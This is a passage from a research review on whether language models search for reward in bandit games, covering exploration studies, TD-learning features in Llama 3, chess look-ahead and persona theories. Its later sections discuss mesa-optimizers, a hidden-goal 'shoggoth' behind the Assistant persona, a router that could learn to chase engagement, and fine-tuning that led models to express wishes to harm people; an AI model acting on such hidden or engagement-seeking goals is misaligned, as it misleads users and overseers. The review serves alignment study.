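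They also tried to diagnose the failure from single decisions. They gave GPT-3.5 50 records of 30 rounds, produced by random play, UCB or Thompson sampling, and asked for the next choice. The results depended heavily on how the record was produced. UCB, for example, picked the least-tried button 46% of the time after random play but 9% of the time after its own play. GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt fell within the range of the good algorithms on these single choices, but still failed over whole games. An experimenter who checks only whether each choice looks reasonable can therefore miss a suffix failure.

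### BanditBench

*EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to a suite of 16 versions of the bandit problem, called BanditBench. The versions have five or 20 arms, all-or-nothing or continuous rewards, and an easy or hard setting. Some label the arms with codes such as "Video AA" and others with invented product names. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meaning of the labels biases how models explore. *EVOLVE* tested two small models, Gemma 2B and 9B, and two larger ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro.

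Each combination of model and method has a win rate, the share of comparisons with the other combinations in which it earned significantly more reward over 30 runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate rose from 45.5% with a raw record to 60.0% with a summary, and Flash's rose from 27.7% to 34.8%. UCB's win rate was 90.6%. The summary had no consistent effect on the smallest models, and Gemma 9B's win rate fell from 10.5% to 5.3% with it.

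Nie and colleagues also tracked how often each player chose the best arm, to measure whether it improved as its record grew. Win rates can't show this because they only rank players against each other. UCB's share rose from 32.7% at round 100 to 65.0% at round 1,000. Gemini 1.5 Flash with a summary went from 9.3% to 10.7%, so it learned very little from the 900 extra rounds. Picking at random would find the best arm 5% of the time with 20 arms and 20% of the time with five. Flash's evenness score fell from 10.2% to 1.1%, or to about a tenth, as the game became ten times longer, so it must have almost never gone back to the arm it had tried least.

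### Choosing from a complete record

A suffix failure can happen because the player never gathered evidence that the best arm is best, or because it gathered that evidence and misread it. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) separates the two causes. In its exploitation puzzles, the prompt contains a finished record that lists the same number of rewards for each of five arms, and the model only has to name the arm with the highest average.

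GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly even at this. They did worse when the top two averages were close, and also as the record grew longer, although more data makes the true best arm easier to identify. A later revision of the paper added OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which reason at length before they answer, and GPT-5-mini solved every puzzle. So part of GPT-4's trouble in the button game was doing arithmetic over a long list, which newer models can now do, at least with five arms.

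Language models have not overcome this difficulty in general. In contextual bandit problems, the reward of each button also depends on something the player sees before choosing, such as numbers on a screen, so a short table of averages cannot summarize past choices and rewards. With two buttons and two numbers, the GPT-5 models beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but linear regression, a standard statistical method, beat them all. When GPT-4 could run its own Python code, it did better than the newer GPT-5.2. In a version with verbal descriptions and nonlinear rewards, linear regression found the best action only 70% of the time, and every model still did significantly worse.

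Harris and Slivkins also tested exploration separately, and the models did well, but on a different kind of task. A model had to propose a short list of candidates from a huge set, for example ten films out of 1,682, and UCB then found the best one on the list by trial. UCB earned about 29% more reward from a list by the small model Mistral 7B than from a random list. The model used its knowledge of which films people tend to like to make the list before it had seen any rewards. UCB did all the learning from rewards, so the result has little bearing on P1.

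### Stating the right rule and pressing the wrong button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured how many arms three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, tried at least once in games of 50 rounds. With ten arms and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms and the larger two tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter. The models tried nearly all of these arms in the first ten rounds, then kept to arms they had already tried, mostly the best of them. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried fewer than half.

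When the experimenters gave the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, records in which one action appeared over and over, it also tended to choose that action again regardless of its reward, up to 96% of the time. The largest model did this only 14% of the time, but it still chose greedily. Copying the most frequent action isn't selecting for reward at all, so the smallest model fails P2 more clearly than P1.

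In one experiment, the researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. The model's calculation gave the right arm the highest score in 87% of rounds. In those rounds, it chose that arm only 21% of the time. In 58%, it made what they call a greedy choice, picking the arm with the highest UCB score among those it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives the share of greedy choices as 64%. They describe this as a gap between knowing and doing.

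Under the paper's definitions, a choice can be greedy but incorrect only if the arm with the highest UCB score is one the model has never tried. When Gemma 2 made such a choice, it had written down that an untried arm was the right one but picked an arm it had already tried. It therefore falls short of the test case of a model that writes out UCB and follows it, because in most rounds something other than the written search determined its choice.

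### Training and outside help

Models can improve by learning from UCB's games. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on many of these games to predict UCB's next choice from the raw record. Flash's win rate rose from 27.7% to 65.6%, higher than any the larger Pro model reached. Part of the gain carried over to harder problems: fine-tuning on the easiest games with five arms raised Flash's win rate on hard games with 20 arms from 34.0% to 48.4%. Putting five of UCB's games in the prompt, without fine-tuning, also helped Flash but made Pro slightly worse.

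Schmied and colleagues did the same with Gemma 2 on 32,000 games played by UCB. The 2-billion-parameter model then had about as little regret as UCB, even when it had to answer without written reasoning. A small network can evidently carry out a good policy for these short games in a single forward pass, so the failures of models without this training do not reflect a limit on what such networks can compute.

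Training on reward had a weaker effect. In the same study, reinforcement learning adjusted the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models toward whatever reasoning had led to more reward in bandit games. Regret fell, but the game's reward taught rather little exploration. The share of arms that the smaller model tried rose only from 40% to roughly 50%. It reached 70% when the experimenters gave the model an extra point during training for each new arm it tried.

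Another approach changes the program around the model and leaves the weights alone. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) first confirmed the problem on Llama 3.1 8B, in 20 games of 500 rounds modeled on the five-button task. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7, the model had suffix failures in 90% of games, chose the best arm in 10% of rounds and had regret of 90. Random play among five arms would have produced regret of 80. These figures are consistent with a model that pressed a single button throughout each game and happened to pick the best one in two of the 20 games. On that evidence, Llama 3.1 8B fails P1 even in the least demanding sense.

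Their program prompts the model for several candidate actions, scores each by the probability the model assigns to its wording, and draws one at random. It draws almost evenly early in the game and increasingly favors the highest-scoring candidate later. Suffix failures dropped to zero and regret to 28.7, compared with 25.7 for Thompson sampling and 17.6 for UCB. Raising the temperature to 1.5 was enough to achieve most of this improvement, with no suffix failures and regret of 34.6. Once some source of randomness had added evidence about every arm to the record, the model's own probabilities tended to be higher for the better arms. The model lacked any tendency to seek out that evidence, so the program had to supply the exploration from outside.

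*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses "in-context exploration" for a different skill, which is trying more hypotheses before answering. To teach this, the method rewards a model during training for longer and less repetitive reasoning when it fails to solve a problem. This raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by a few percentage points. A model could become good at this skill and remain bad at trying neglected arms in a bandit problem, because it can drop a hypothesis without using up a round, whereas each test of an arm uses one.

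### What is known about reasoning models

We know of no full bandit test of the strongest reasoning models of 2026. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested many models, including GPT-5 models, on a related game in which one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the other three do so 50% of the time. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the one it thinks is the 90% button. Some buttons may be unavailable in each round. Only the final answer counts, so the only downside of sampling a bad button is losing the chance to sample a better one.

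This design separates errors caused by poor sampling from errors caused by poor inference. The researchers calculate how often an ideal reasoner would name the right button using only the evidence the player collected. The gap between that rate and an ideal player's score measures poor sampling, and the gap between that rate and the player's actual score measures poor inference. An ideal player succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment averaged about 61%, roughly level with the best model, GPT-5-mini.

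Long reasoning helped mainly with inference. Across eight models tested with and without it, long reasoning cut the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor sampling by 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model sampled worse than people. The experimenters measured one model's reasoning and found that it wrote more while deciding what to sample than while deciding on its final answer, so the imbalance in that model was not due to reasoning less about sampling.

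The models' poor sampling in this game cannot be the greedy exploration that Schmied and colleagues found in Gemma 2. The ideal player samples the available button that currently looks most likely to be biased, so a player who is too quick to follow the leading candidate would do well. GPT-5 sampled almost as if it had seen no evidence when it had to answer without long reasoning. Long reasoning made it follow the evidence much more closely, though still less closely than it should have. The result shows that reasoning models are better at using evidence than at gathering it, but it does not show how they would play a standard bandit game, where gathering evidence means giving up reward.

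Guiomar and colleagues use the label "Base" for models that must answer with a single token, not for models without post-training, so their results do not fill the gap in the evidence about base models.

### Summarizing, estimating uncertainty and choosing

To play well from a raw record, a model has to calculate each arm's average, judge how reliable each average is, and choose an arm based on both. The older models were weak at summarizing the record, but that can't have been their only weakness, because GPT-4 still had suffix failures in six out of ten games when its prompt listed each arm's average and number of presses.

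Nie and colleagues in effect tested the second step. They gave the models each arm's average and UCB's uncertainty bonus, so the models only had to add the two numbers for each arm and choose the arm with the largest total. If the models' only weakness had been estimating uncertainty, this should have brought them close to UCB. Gemini 1.5 Pro won 59.6% of its comparisons, no more than with the plain summary. Flash chose the best arm 16.8% of the time by round 1,000, up from 10.7%, while UCB reached 65.0%. The same help made a much larger difference in contextual problems, where Pro's win rate rose from 7.1% to 64.3%. The estimates in those problems require substantial calculation, which the models evidently could not do unaided.

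In ordinary bandit problems, the remaining difficulty is choosing an arm, particularly choosing one for the information it might provide. The clearest example is Gemma 2, which did not press untried arms that its own calculation favored. Schmied and colleagues also found that when a program tried every arm once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB, and they infer that models choose well once they have enough information. However, their games lasted only 50 rounds, many of which UCB spends exploring, so a purely greedy player with the same head start might also have come close. With 20 arms, the two larger models had less regret than UCB even without the head start, which the researchers attribute to the short games.

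P1 therefore holds only loosely for the models in these studies. Some of them beat random play, few find the best arm reliably without help from a program or special training, and at least one does worse than chance. Whether P1 holds for the newest reasoning models is an open question. GPT-5-mini's perfect score on the exploitation puzzles shows that it can tell from a record which arm has done best, but Greedy would also score perfectly, and it stops choosing the best arm in nearly half its games. Only full games can show whether GPT-5-mini does better, and forty games of 100 rounds would take 4,000 queries.

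## The explanation by internal search

P3 is the claim that when a prompted model finds the best arm, the network has compared the arms and picked the one with the highest predicted reward. A lookup table could perform just as well without comparing anything, so evidence for P3 has to come from the network's activations or from reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

### The steps of a search inside the network

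Suppose the record contains twelve rounds and the model must name a color immediately. To search within that single forward pass, the network has to represent each candidate button separately in its activations and give each one a score, such as its estimated average reward based on the record. It then has to compare the scores and pass the winner to the output, so that "green" becomes the most probable next word if green scored highest.

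A transformer can do this for all five buttons in parallel, without a loop that takes them one at a time. Its attention layers can gather scattered items from a list, such as every reward that followed "green". The comparison is harder to locate. A language model always ends its forward pass by giving each possible next token a number, which the program running the model converts into a probability. If the estimate of green's reward feeds directly into the number for "green", the buttons aren't compared until that final step, and at temperature 0 the program picks the one with the highest number.

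Outputs can also look like values when nothing inside the network represents a value. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use a standard result to explain why a capable model might contain information about value. It concerns an idealized agent that chooses at random but favors better actions. The agent's probabilities satisfy

log π(a) = [Q(a) − V] / τ,

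where Q(a) is the value of action a, V is one number for the whole situation, and τ sets how random the agent is. But the equation can be read in either direction. Anyone can take the logarithms of a player's probabilities, multiply them by τ and call the results values, even if the player is a lookup table. Evidence of search therefore needs scores that exist earlier in the network, apart from the choice, and a change to one of those scores has to change the choice.

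### Learning values, picking the highest and looking ahead

People who say that a model searches may mean that it learns the value of each option from a history, picks the option with the highest value, or looks ahead through the consequences of each option. These abilities can occur separately. An accountant can estimate what each slot machine pays from its records without ever playing. A model given a table of averages can pick the highest without learning anything from the history behind them. A chess program can look ahead without any history of past games.

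Picking the highest value and looking ahead can lead to different choices even in a tiny bandit problem. Suppose two rounds remain. Button A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55. Nobody has pressed button B, and its probability could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, so its expected reward is 0.5. A player who picks the highest value presses A twice and expects 1.10. A player who looks ahead considers what it could do after trying B. If B pays, its estimated average rises to 2/3 and the player presses it again. If B doesn't pay, the player goes back to A. The expected total from trying B is

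0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.11,

which is slightly better than pressing A twice. With only one round left, A would be the right choice.

Exploration is worthwhile for this reason, and UCB's bonus for options it is uncertain about is a substitute for looking ahead that takes less computation. A model that learns the value of each option and picks the highest, without looking ahead or using such a substitute, will play like Greedy.

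### Whether picking the larger value is already search

There is a good case that a network is searching if it contains an estimate of each of two buttons' values and names the button with the larger estimate. The definition requires a space of options, a represented objective and selection by score, but no minimum number of options. Two is very few, but any higher minimum would be arbitrary. A chess program that evaluates each legal move only one step ahead and takes the best is still a search program, though a poor one. A prompted model also has to recalculate the values from the record in every round, which an amortized heuristic does not do.

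Those who disagree can point to image classifiers, which score every label and output the one with the highest score. Hubinger and colleagues say that most image classifiers don't perform a search. On this view, most of the computation goes into producing the values, and picking the larger of two numbers is no more a search than weighing two objects on a pair of scales. A system that only compares ready-made values also can't discover that an unpromising move leads to a good outcome. That ability is much of what makes search powerful, and it is why people worry about a search with the wrong objective.

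The definition's wording favors the first answer if the scores measure expected reward. A classifier's scores measure how likely a label is to be right, so they are closer to a language model's token probabilities than to estimates of how well an action serves a goal. But if P3 is true only in this minimal sense, it supports a much weaker conclusion than if it included looking ahead. The model would be a mesa-optimizer about as sophisticated as Greedy.

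### Temporal-difference learning

Most of the evidence from inside networks concerns how they learn values, and in particular whether they use temporal-difference learning, or TD learning. This is a standard way to learn the value of actions whose rewards arrive later. An agent in situation s takes action a, receives reward r and finds itself in situation s′. It then calculates the temporal-difference error

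δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and corrects its estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × δ.

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects after taking action a in situation s. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The error is positive when the outcome is better than expected. This version of TD learning, which assumes the agent will take the best next action, is called Q-learning.

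Consider a game with two choices per episode. Going left leads to an apple and gives no points, and going right from the apple gives 9 points. All value estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. In the first episode, the agent goes left and then right. The error for the first choice is 0, because the reward and the estimates are all 0. The error for the second is 9, so the estimate for going right from the apple rises to 0.9. If the agent repeats these choices in the next episode, the error for going left is 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89, because going right from the apple now has an estimated value of 0.9. The estimate for going left then rises to about 0.09. Over many episodes, this estimate keeps rising because of the 9 points that follow.

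An agent that learns this way doesn't have to look ahead. Once the value of going left includes the points that come later, the agent can choose by comparing two values at the start, without considering the apples. Evidence of Q-learning in a language model would therefore be evidence of learned values and, if anything, would suggest that the model does not plan.

### Llama 3 on a two-step task

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for TD learning in Meta's Llama 3 70B. They describe the model as trained only to predict the next token. That fits the base model, but they don't say whether they used it or the version that Meta trained further to follow instructions. This matters because the bandit studies contain almost no evidence about base models.

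The model played the apple game, with a matching branch in which going right leads to an orange. Moves and points were deterministic. The experimenters ran 100 games of 30 episodes and chose the actions in the first seven episodes at random, so the model did not have to explore entirely by itself. The prompt began by describing the model as "an optimal reinforcement learning agent". Llama 3 70B earned significantly more points than random play and often found the best route. The version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance.

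To see how the larger model chose, the experimenters fitted several simple algorithms to its choices. They measured fit by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when an algorithm predicts the choices better. Q-learning scored 2,729. A myopic version with γ set to 0, which counts only the next reward, scored 2,864. An algorithm that repeats the most frequent past choices scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

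Q-learning and the myopic player value the second choice of an episode in the same way, because nothing comes after it. They differ on the first choice, which never earns points immediately, so the myopic player has no preference there. Q-learning's better fit therefore suggests that Llama took later points into account in its first choice. The difference in fit is statistically reliable (p = 0.001 across the 100 games) but small. The gap of 135 is spread over 6,000 choices, or 4,600 without the random ones, so Q-learning gave the typical choice a probability only 2% to 3% higher, in relative terms, than the myopic player did.

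A player could also take later points into account without TD learning, by remembering how each past episode ended and giving both choices credit for the final score. Demircan and colleagues tried one such player, which favors whatever it did in the best episode so far. It predicted Llama's choices less well than Q-learning did. They did not fit a player that averages the final scores for each first move, or one that learns where each move leads and plans a route. Either might have matched Llama's choices as well as Q-learning did.

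They then looked inside the network. At each of its 80 layers, Llama represents a token as a list of 8,192 numbers, and a single number rarely has one clear meaning. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the list from a few active features. The feature that most closely matched the TD error of the fitted Q-learning player was in layer 34. Their correlation was 0.58, so the TD error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. The feature also jumped, as a TD error should, when they changed the rewards or the effects of the moves mid-game. Other features tracked the Q-values.

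The correlations alone would be weak evidence, since this was the best match among all the features in 80 layers. But when the researchers set the layer 34 feature to 0 before each choice, Llama earned significantly less and its choices looked less like Q-learning's. When they multiplied the feature by −10, features in later layers matched the Q-values and TD errors less closely. As a control, they disabled the feature in layer 34 least correlated with the TD error, and the choices still fitted Q-learning as well as before. This control is fairly easy to pass, because a feature unrelated to the TD error may have little effect on anything. A harder control would be to disable a feature that influences the output just as strongly but has nothing to do with reward.

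The experiment supports the scoring step of a search, but it didn't test the comparison step. To do that, the researchers would have had to raise only the represented value of going left and see whether the model went left. Their replications suggest that a network can contain something like the right scores and still use them poorly, so the comparison shouldn't be taken for granted. In Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, they found features that matched the values and TD errors about as well as Llama's did, but both models played the game worse than Llama.

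### The same signal without a choice or a reward

In a further experiment, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to find a goal in a grid of 25 squares. The agents received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. Llama read the record of an agent's moves and rewards and predicted the agent's next move. The researchers found features in Llama whose correlation with the agent's TD error was at least 0.75, higher than in the game that Llama played itself. Disabling four of these features made Llama's predictions significantly worse.

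Llama did use the rewards, since its predictions were worse when the experimenters replaced the rewards with random ones. In a larger grid, where agents started from a different square each time, a player that copies the best past episode stayed near chance while Llama's predictions kept improving, so Llama was not only repeating familiar routes. But the values Llama represented were those of the agent in the record. Llama needed them to predict what that agent would do, and did not itself benefit from the goal square.

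This also weakens the interpretation of the apple game. A base model that "plays" is still predicting the next word of a text about a player, so a value inside it may be an estimate of what that player would prefer. The features look the same whether they encode the model's own objective or are part of a prediction about the player, and in the second case the model represents an objective without necessarily having it as its own.

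The other experiment had no rewards. The researchers placed 15 words on a graph, in three groups of five, and produced a long sequence by moving at random between neighboring words. Llama had to predict the next word. Each word had four neighbors, so the best possible accuracy was 25%. Llama reached 24.3%.

TD learning can also learn which situations tend to follow which. In place of expected reward, an agent can estimate M(s, x), the discounted number of times it will visit x after being in s. The error has the same form as before:

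δ(x) = [1 if s = x, otherwise 0] + γ × M(s′, x) − M(s, x).

Features in Llama correlated with these TD errors at up to 0.60. They correlated at only up to 0.18 with a simpler signal, which was how unlikely each word was based on counts of which word follows which. When the researchers disabled the feature that best matched the TD error, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%.

So TD errors, or something much like them, seem to help a language model predict sequences of many kinds. Demircan and colleagues similarly suggest that TD learning helps next-token prediction by allowing a more general model of the task. That makes their finding more interesting as a fact about in-context learning but less useful for P3. A network that computes a TD error over words on a graph has no goal in doing so, so finding a TD error in a network doesn't show that the network has an objective about reward.

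### What transformer layers can compute

Correlations don't explain how a network with fixed weights could carry out TD learning. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer can do it, with each layer performing one round of updates.

Their prompt is a table of numbers. Each column describes one step of experience. It contains a numerical description φ of the situation, the discounted description of the next situation, and the reward. One extra column describes the situation whose value the network must estimate. The estimate is w · φ, a weighted sum of the numbers in φ, and the weights w start at 0. From one layer to the next they change by

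w_new = w + (C / n) × Σ (R + γ w · φ′ − w · φ) φ,

where the sum runs over the n steps in the context and C sets the size of the update. The part in parentheses is a TD error. The network never writes w down anywhere. The slot that held a step's reward at the start holds that step's current TD error after each layer, and the last slot of the extra column holds the value estimate with its sign reversed.

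For example, suppose a record of the apple game has two steps, from the start to the apple for 0 points and from the apple to the end for 9 points, with no discounting. With C = 1 and n = 2, each layer corrects a value by half its error. After one layer, the apple is worth 4.5 and the start is worth 0. After two layers they are worth 6.75 and 2.25, and after three they are worth about 7.9 and 4.5. Both values approach 9 as layers are added. The network's weights don't change, and the additional layers take the place of repeated learning.

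The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. Wang and colleagues also trained small transformers to see whether training would produce such weights. One transformer had three layers that shared their weights, and nothing in the training forced it to use TD learning. After 4,000 randomly generated tasks, its weights closely matched those in the proof. This did not happen when the tasks were too uniform, for example when the descriptions of the situations were always the same, apparently because a network learns a general method only if easier solutions don't work.

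*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adds a proof that weights of this kind are among those that minimize the training loss. The proof does not show that training will always reach them, or that no other weights do equally well. The paper also mentions constructions by Lin and colleagues in which a transformer runs Thompson sampling and an algorithm related to UCB. These are closer to what a bandit player needs, but they are very complicated, and there is no evidence that training can find them.

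The results from small networks do not establish that a language model does any of this. Those networks were trained directly to estimate values, mostly with a simplified form of attention, and received each step of experience as one column of the input, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text and reads a record as words. The TD-like features in Llama are consistent with a similar mechanism, but Demircan and colleagues did not trace how the network produces them and list this as an open problem.

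Even a complete demonstration would not show a network choosing actions, because the networks in these studies estimate the value of situations for an agent whose policy is already fixed. They would therefore be mesa-optimizers only in the loose sense in which von Oswald and colleagues use the term.

### Look-ahead in chess networks and planned rhymes

The best evidence that a trained network can look ahead comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a hand-written search over possible moves with a policy network that proposes a move from the board in a single forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network without the search, using puzzles selected to have one best line of play and to be hard to solve without considering later moves.

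The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a language model treats a token, so the researchers could alter the activations on one square at a time. Altering the activations on squares where later moves would land had unusually large effects on the network's choice of first move. Some attention heads, which carry information between squares, moved it from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple decoder could read the best move two turns ahead from the activations with 92% accuracy.

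This is stronger than the evidence from Llama, because the activations represent particular future moves and altering them changes the network's current choice. It still does not show a complete search, since a network could represent the best continuation without having compared it with any other. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much the network looks ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

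Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles whose solutions the network seemed to forget, and concluded that learned priors override the look-ahead. Gemma 2 did something comparable when it worked out the right arm in writing and then chose a different one. If the same can happen inside a single forward pass, finding a search in a network is not enough to explain its choices.

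A language model has shown a modest form of planning in verse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. That line normally ended in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So the network represented more than one candidate for a word several steps away, and the candidate it used shaped the words in between.

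The rhymes and the chess puzzles make it hard to argue that forward passes can't search. They give less reason to think that a prompted model searches in a bandit game, because ordinary text seldom rewards carefully estimating the value of five buttons. By contrast, Leela's network was trained extensively on a game that rewards looking ahead, and every rhyming poem in a language model's training data rewards planning the end of a line.

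### Search in written reasoning

A model that is allowed to reason before it answers can write out every step of a search, as it does if it writes out UCB and follows it. It can also look ahead in a way that would be difficult in one forward pass. In the example with buttons A and B, it could write out what it would do if B gave a reward and what it would do if B didn't, then add up the results.

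Search that a model writes out is easier to verify than hidden search, but it explains the model's answer only if the text determines that answer. GPT-4's success with its one good prompt suggests that the text sometimes does, but in Gemma 2's games the text mostly didn't determine the answer.

The network may also contain scores for its own written reasoning. Xu and colleagues studied language models solving problems, mostly in mathematics, and defined the value of a partial solution as the probability that the model would reach the right answer from there. They could predict this value from fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer (a neuron here is one number in the list that represents a token), and called these value neurons. A second group, named dopamine neurons after the brain chemical associated with reward, tracked the TD error from one paragraph to the next. In the paper's examples,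 a dopamine neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

Disabling value neurons made a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 that had received reinforcement learning much worse at mathematics. Setting the top 1% to 0 in a single layer reduced its accuracy on a set of problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers tested, while disabling random neurons left it at 74.6%. Performance on factual recall barely changed, but the researchers checked this only in a layer where mathematics accuracy fell less. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because some of the neurons may simply be ones with very large activations, which a network often can't function without.

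These neurons score the solution the model is already writing. A search would have to score several alternatives and choose among them. Xu and colleagues do use the dopamine neurons to guide a search among possible continuations, but people programmed that search, so it does not satisfy P4. A model that abandoned a line of reasoning because its own value neurons registered a drop, and then chose a better one, would come much closer to satisfying P3. An experimenter could test for this by lowering the activity of those neurons during sound reasoning and seeing whether the model changed course.

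### Whether P3 holds

P3 is plausible for some models that reason in writing, if the system includes the text and the answer follows from the comparison in it. The search is then visible in the text, though it is unclear whether it should count as internal. For a model that must answer immediately, P3 is unproven, because nobody has yet shown, in the same language model on the same reward task, both that the network scores the available actions separately and that its choice depends on comparing those scores. Llama 3 comes closest, but only in the minimal sense of picking the larger value. There is no comparable evidence that a language model in a bandit game looks ahead through the consequences of its actions, which good exploration would require.

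There is also some evidence against P3, at least outside bandit problems. Kwon and colleagues found that shuffled or corrupted records of earlier attempts improved a model's later attempts as much as real records did. A network that calculated the value of its options from the record should do worse when the record is wrong. The improvements therefore did not come from a search for reward, unless the network had another source for those values.

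## The explanation by imitation of an agent in the text

A model can do well in the button game without seeking reward itself if it is continuing a document about someone who does. Training on text teaches a network what tends to come next in many kinds of writing, from stories about gamblers to worked statistics problems. A prompt that says a player wants as many points as possible and then lists that player's choices reads like the start of such a document, and the model continues it by naming the button the player would probably press next. If this explanation is right, the goal of winning points belongs to the player in the text, and the network only predicts what that player does.

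### From simulators to personas

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by a writer who uses the name janus, develops this idea by comparing a text predictor with the laws of physics. The laws govern both animals and rocks, but an animal's goals are not goals of the laws. Janus calls the predictor a simulator and the things it produces simulacra, some of which are agents. These agents can disappear when the scene changes, and one passage can contain several with opposite goals, so it makes little sense to attribute any one agent's goals to the network.

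The essay also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which is that a predictive model can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". A better predictor therefore need not make better choices in a bandit problem, because accurately continuing text about a poor player means choosing poorly.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds applied the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the model continues the dialogue as that character would. They say the model never commits to a single character. In twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot in the same role only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object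 that fits equally well. They describe the model as maintaining a distribution over characters, which narrows as the text grows, and they deny that the underlying simulator has beliefs or goals of its own. They were writing about base models, and they thought it unclear how well the account would hold after reinforcement learning.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this explanation to models with post-training in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic and take many of their examples from its Claude models. In their account, a network learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, which are characters of the kinds found in its training text. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the post-trained model behaves.

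Supporters of this explanation cite evidence that narrow training can change a model's apparent character. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into a client's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made the model more likely to imitate a malicious character. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controls this effect is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. One critic objected online that supporters could have explained the opposite result just as well, since most people who write insecure code mean no harm. The critic asked them to make predictions in advance.

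### Whether anything besides the persona has goals

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behavior comes from the Assistant persona. On what they call the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulation engine, and only the characters it simulates have goals. On the opposite view, the network is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature that has inscrutable goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. They also consider human-like intermediaries, such as an actor persona who plays the Assistant and may distort the part, or an implicit author whose story leads the Assistant to outcomes it did not intend.

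Post-training might also create a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to present. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, the router could learn to switch personas until one held the user's attention, even though no persona had that aim. This case matters for P3 because the router's options would be personas, which are in effect policies, and it would select among them for an objective that came from training. The router would meet the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer if it represented engagement and compared personas by how engaging they were, but not if it followed a fixed pattern that happened to keep users engaged.

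The evidence is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a programmer's notebook file. A pure text predictor would do the same, and nothing in the output suggests an agent separate from the characters it imitates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, showed a preference even when the Assistant was not speaking. The experimenters wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a dice problem, one of the tasks the model most prefers, and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message by saying how the coin landed. It chose heads, which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. In many variants of this test, the base model typically chose each side about half the time.

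The network may have absorbed the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle the matter.

### What imitation predicts about play

The idea of a distribution over characters can be written as a formula. If c stands for a possible character, then

P(next button | text) = the sum, over all c, of P(c | text) × P(next button | c, text).

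The first factor is how well the character fits the text so far, and the second is how likely that character is to press the button. A prompt can therefore change how the model plays by changing who the player seems to be, even if the recorded rewards stay the same.

The model's skill should follow the character's skill, up to the limit of what the network can compute. So when a model prompted to act as an expert plays badly, we can't tell from that alone whether the prompt failed to suggest an expert or the network couldn't compute what an expert would do. In the apple game, the prompt described an optimal agent, but only the larger Llama 3 model beat random play. Marks and colleagues make a similar point with a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better.

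A character described as careless gives a more informative test. If the same model explores well as a patient statistician and badly as an impulsive gambler, its bad play as the gambler can't be due to a lack of ability. The prompt should keep the instruction to win as many points as possible and mention only in passing that the player is impatient, because a model that follows instructions would play carelessly if told to, whether or not it was imitating anyone. The mention of impatience should not affect the choices of a model that selects buttons for expected reward.

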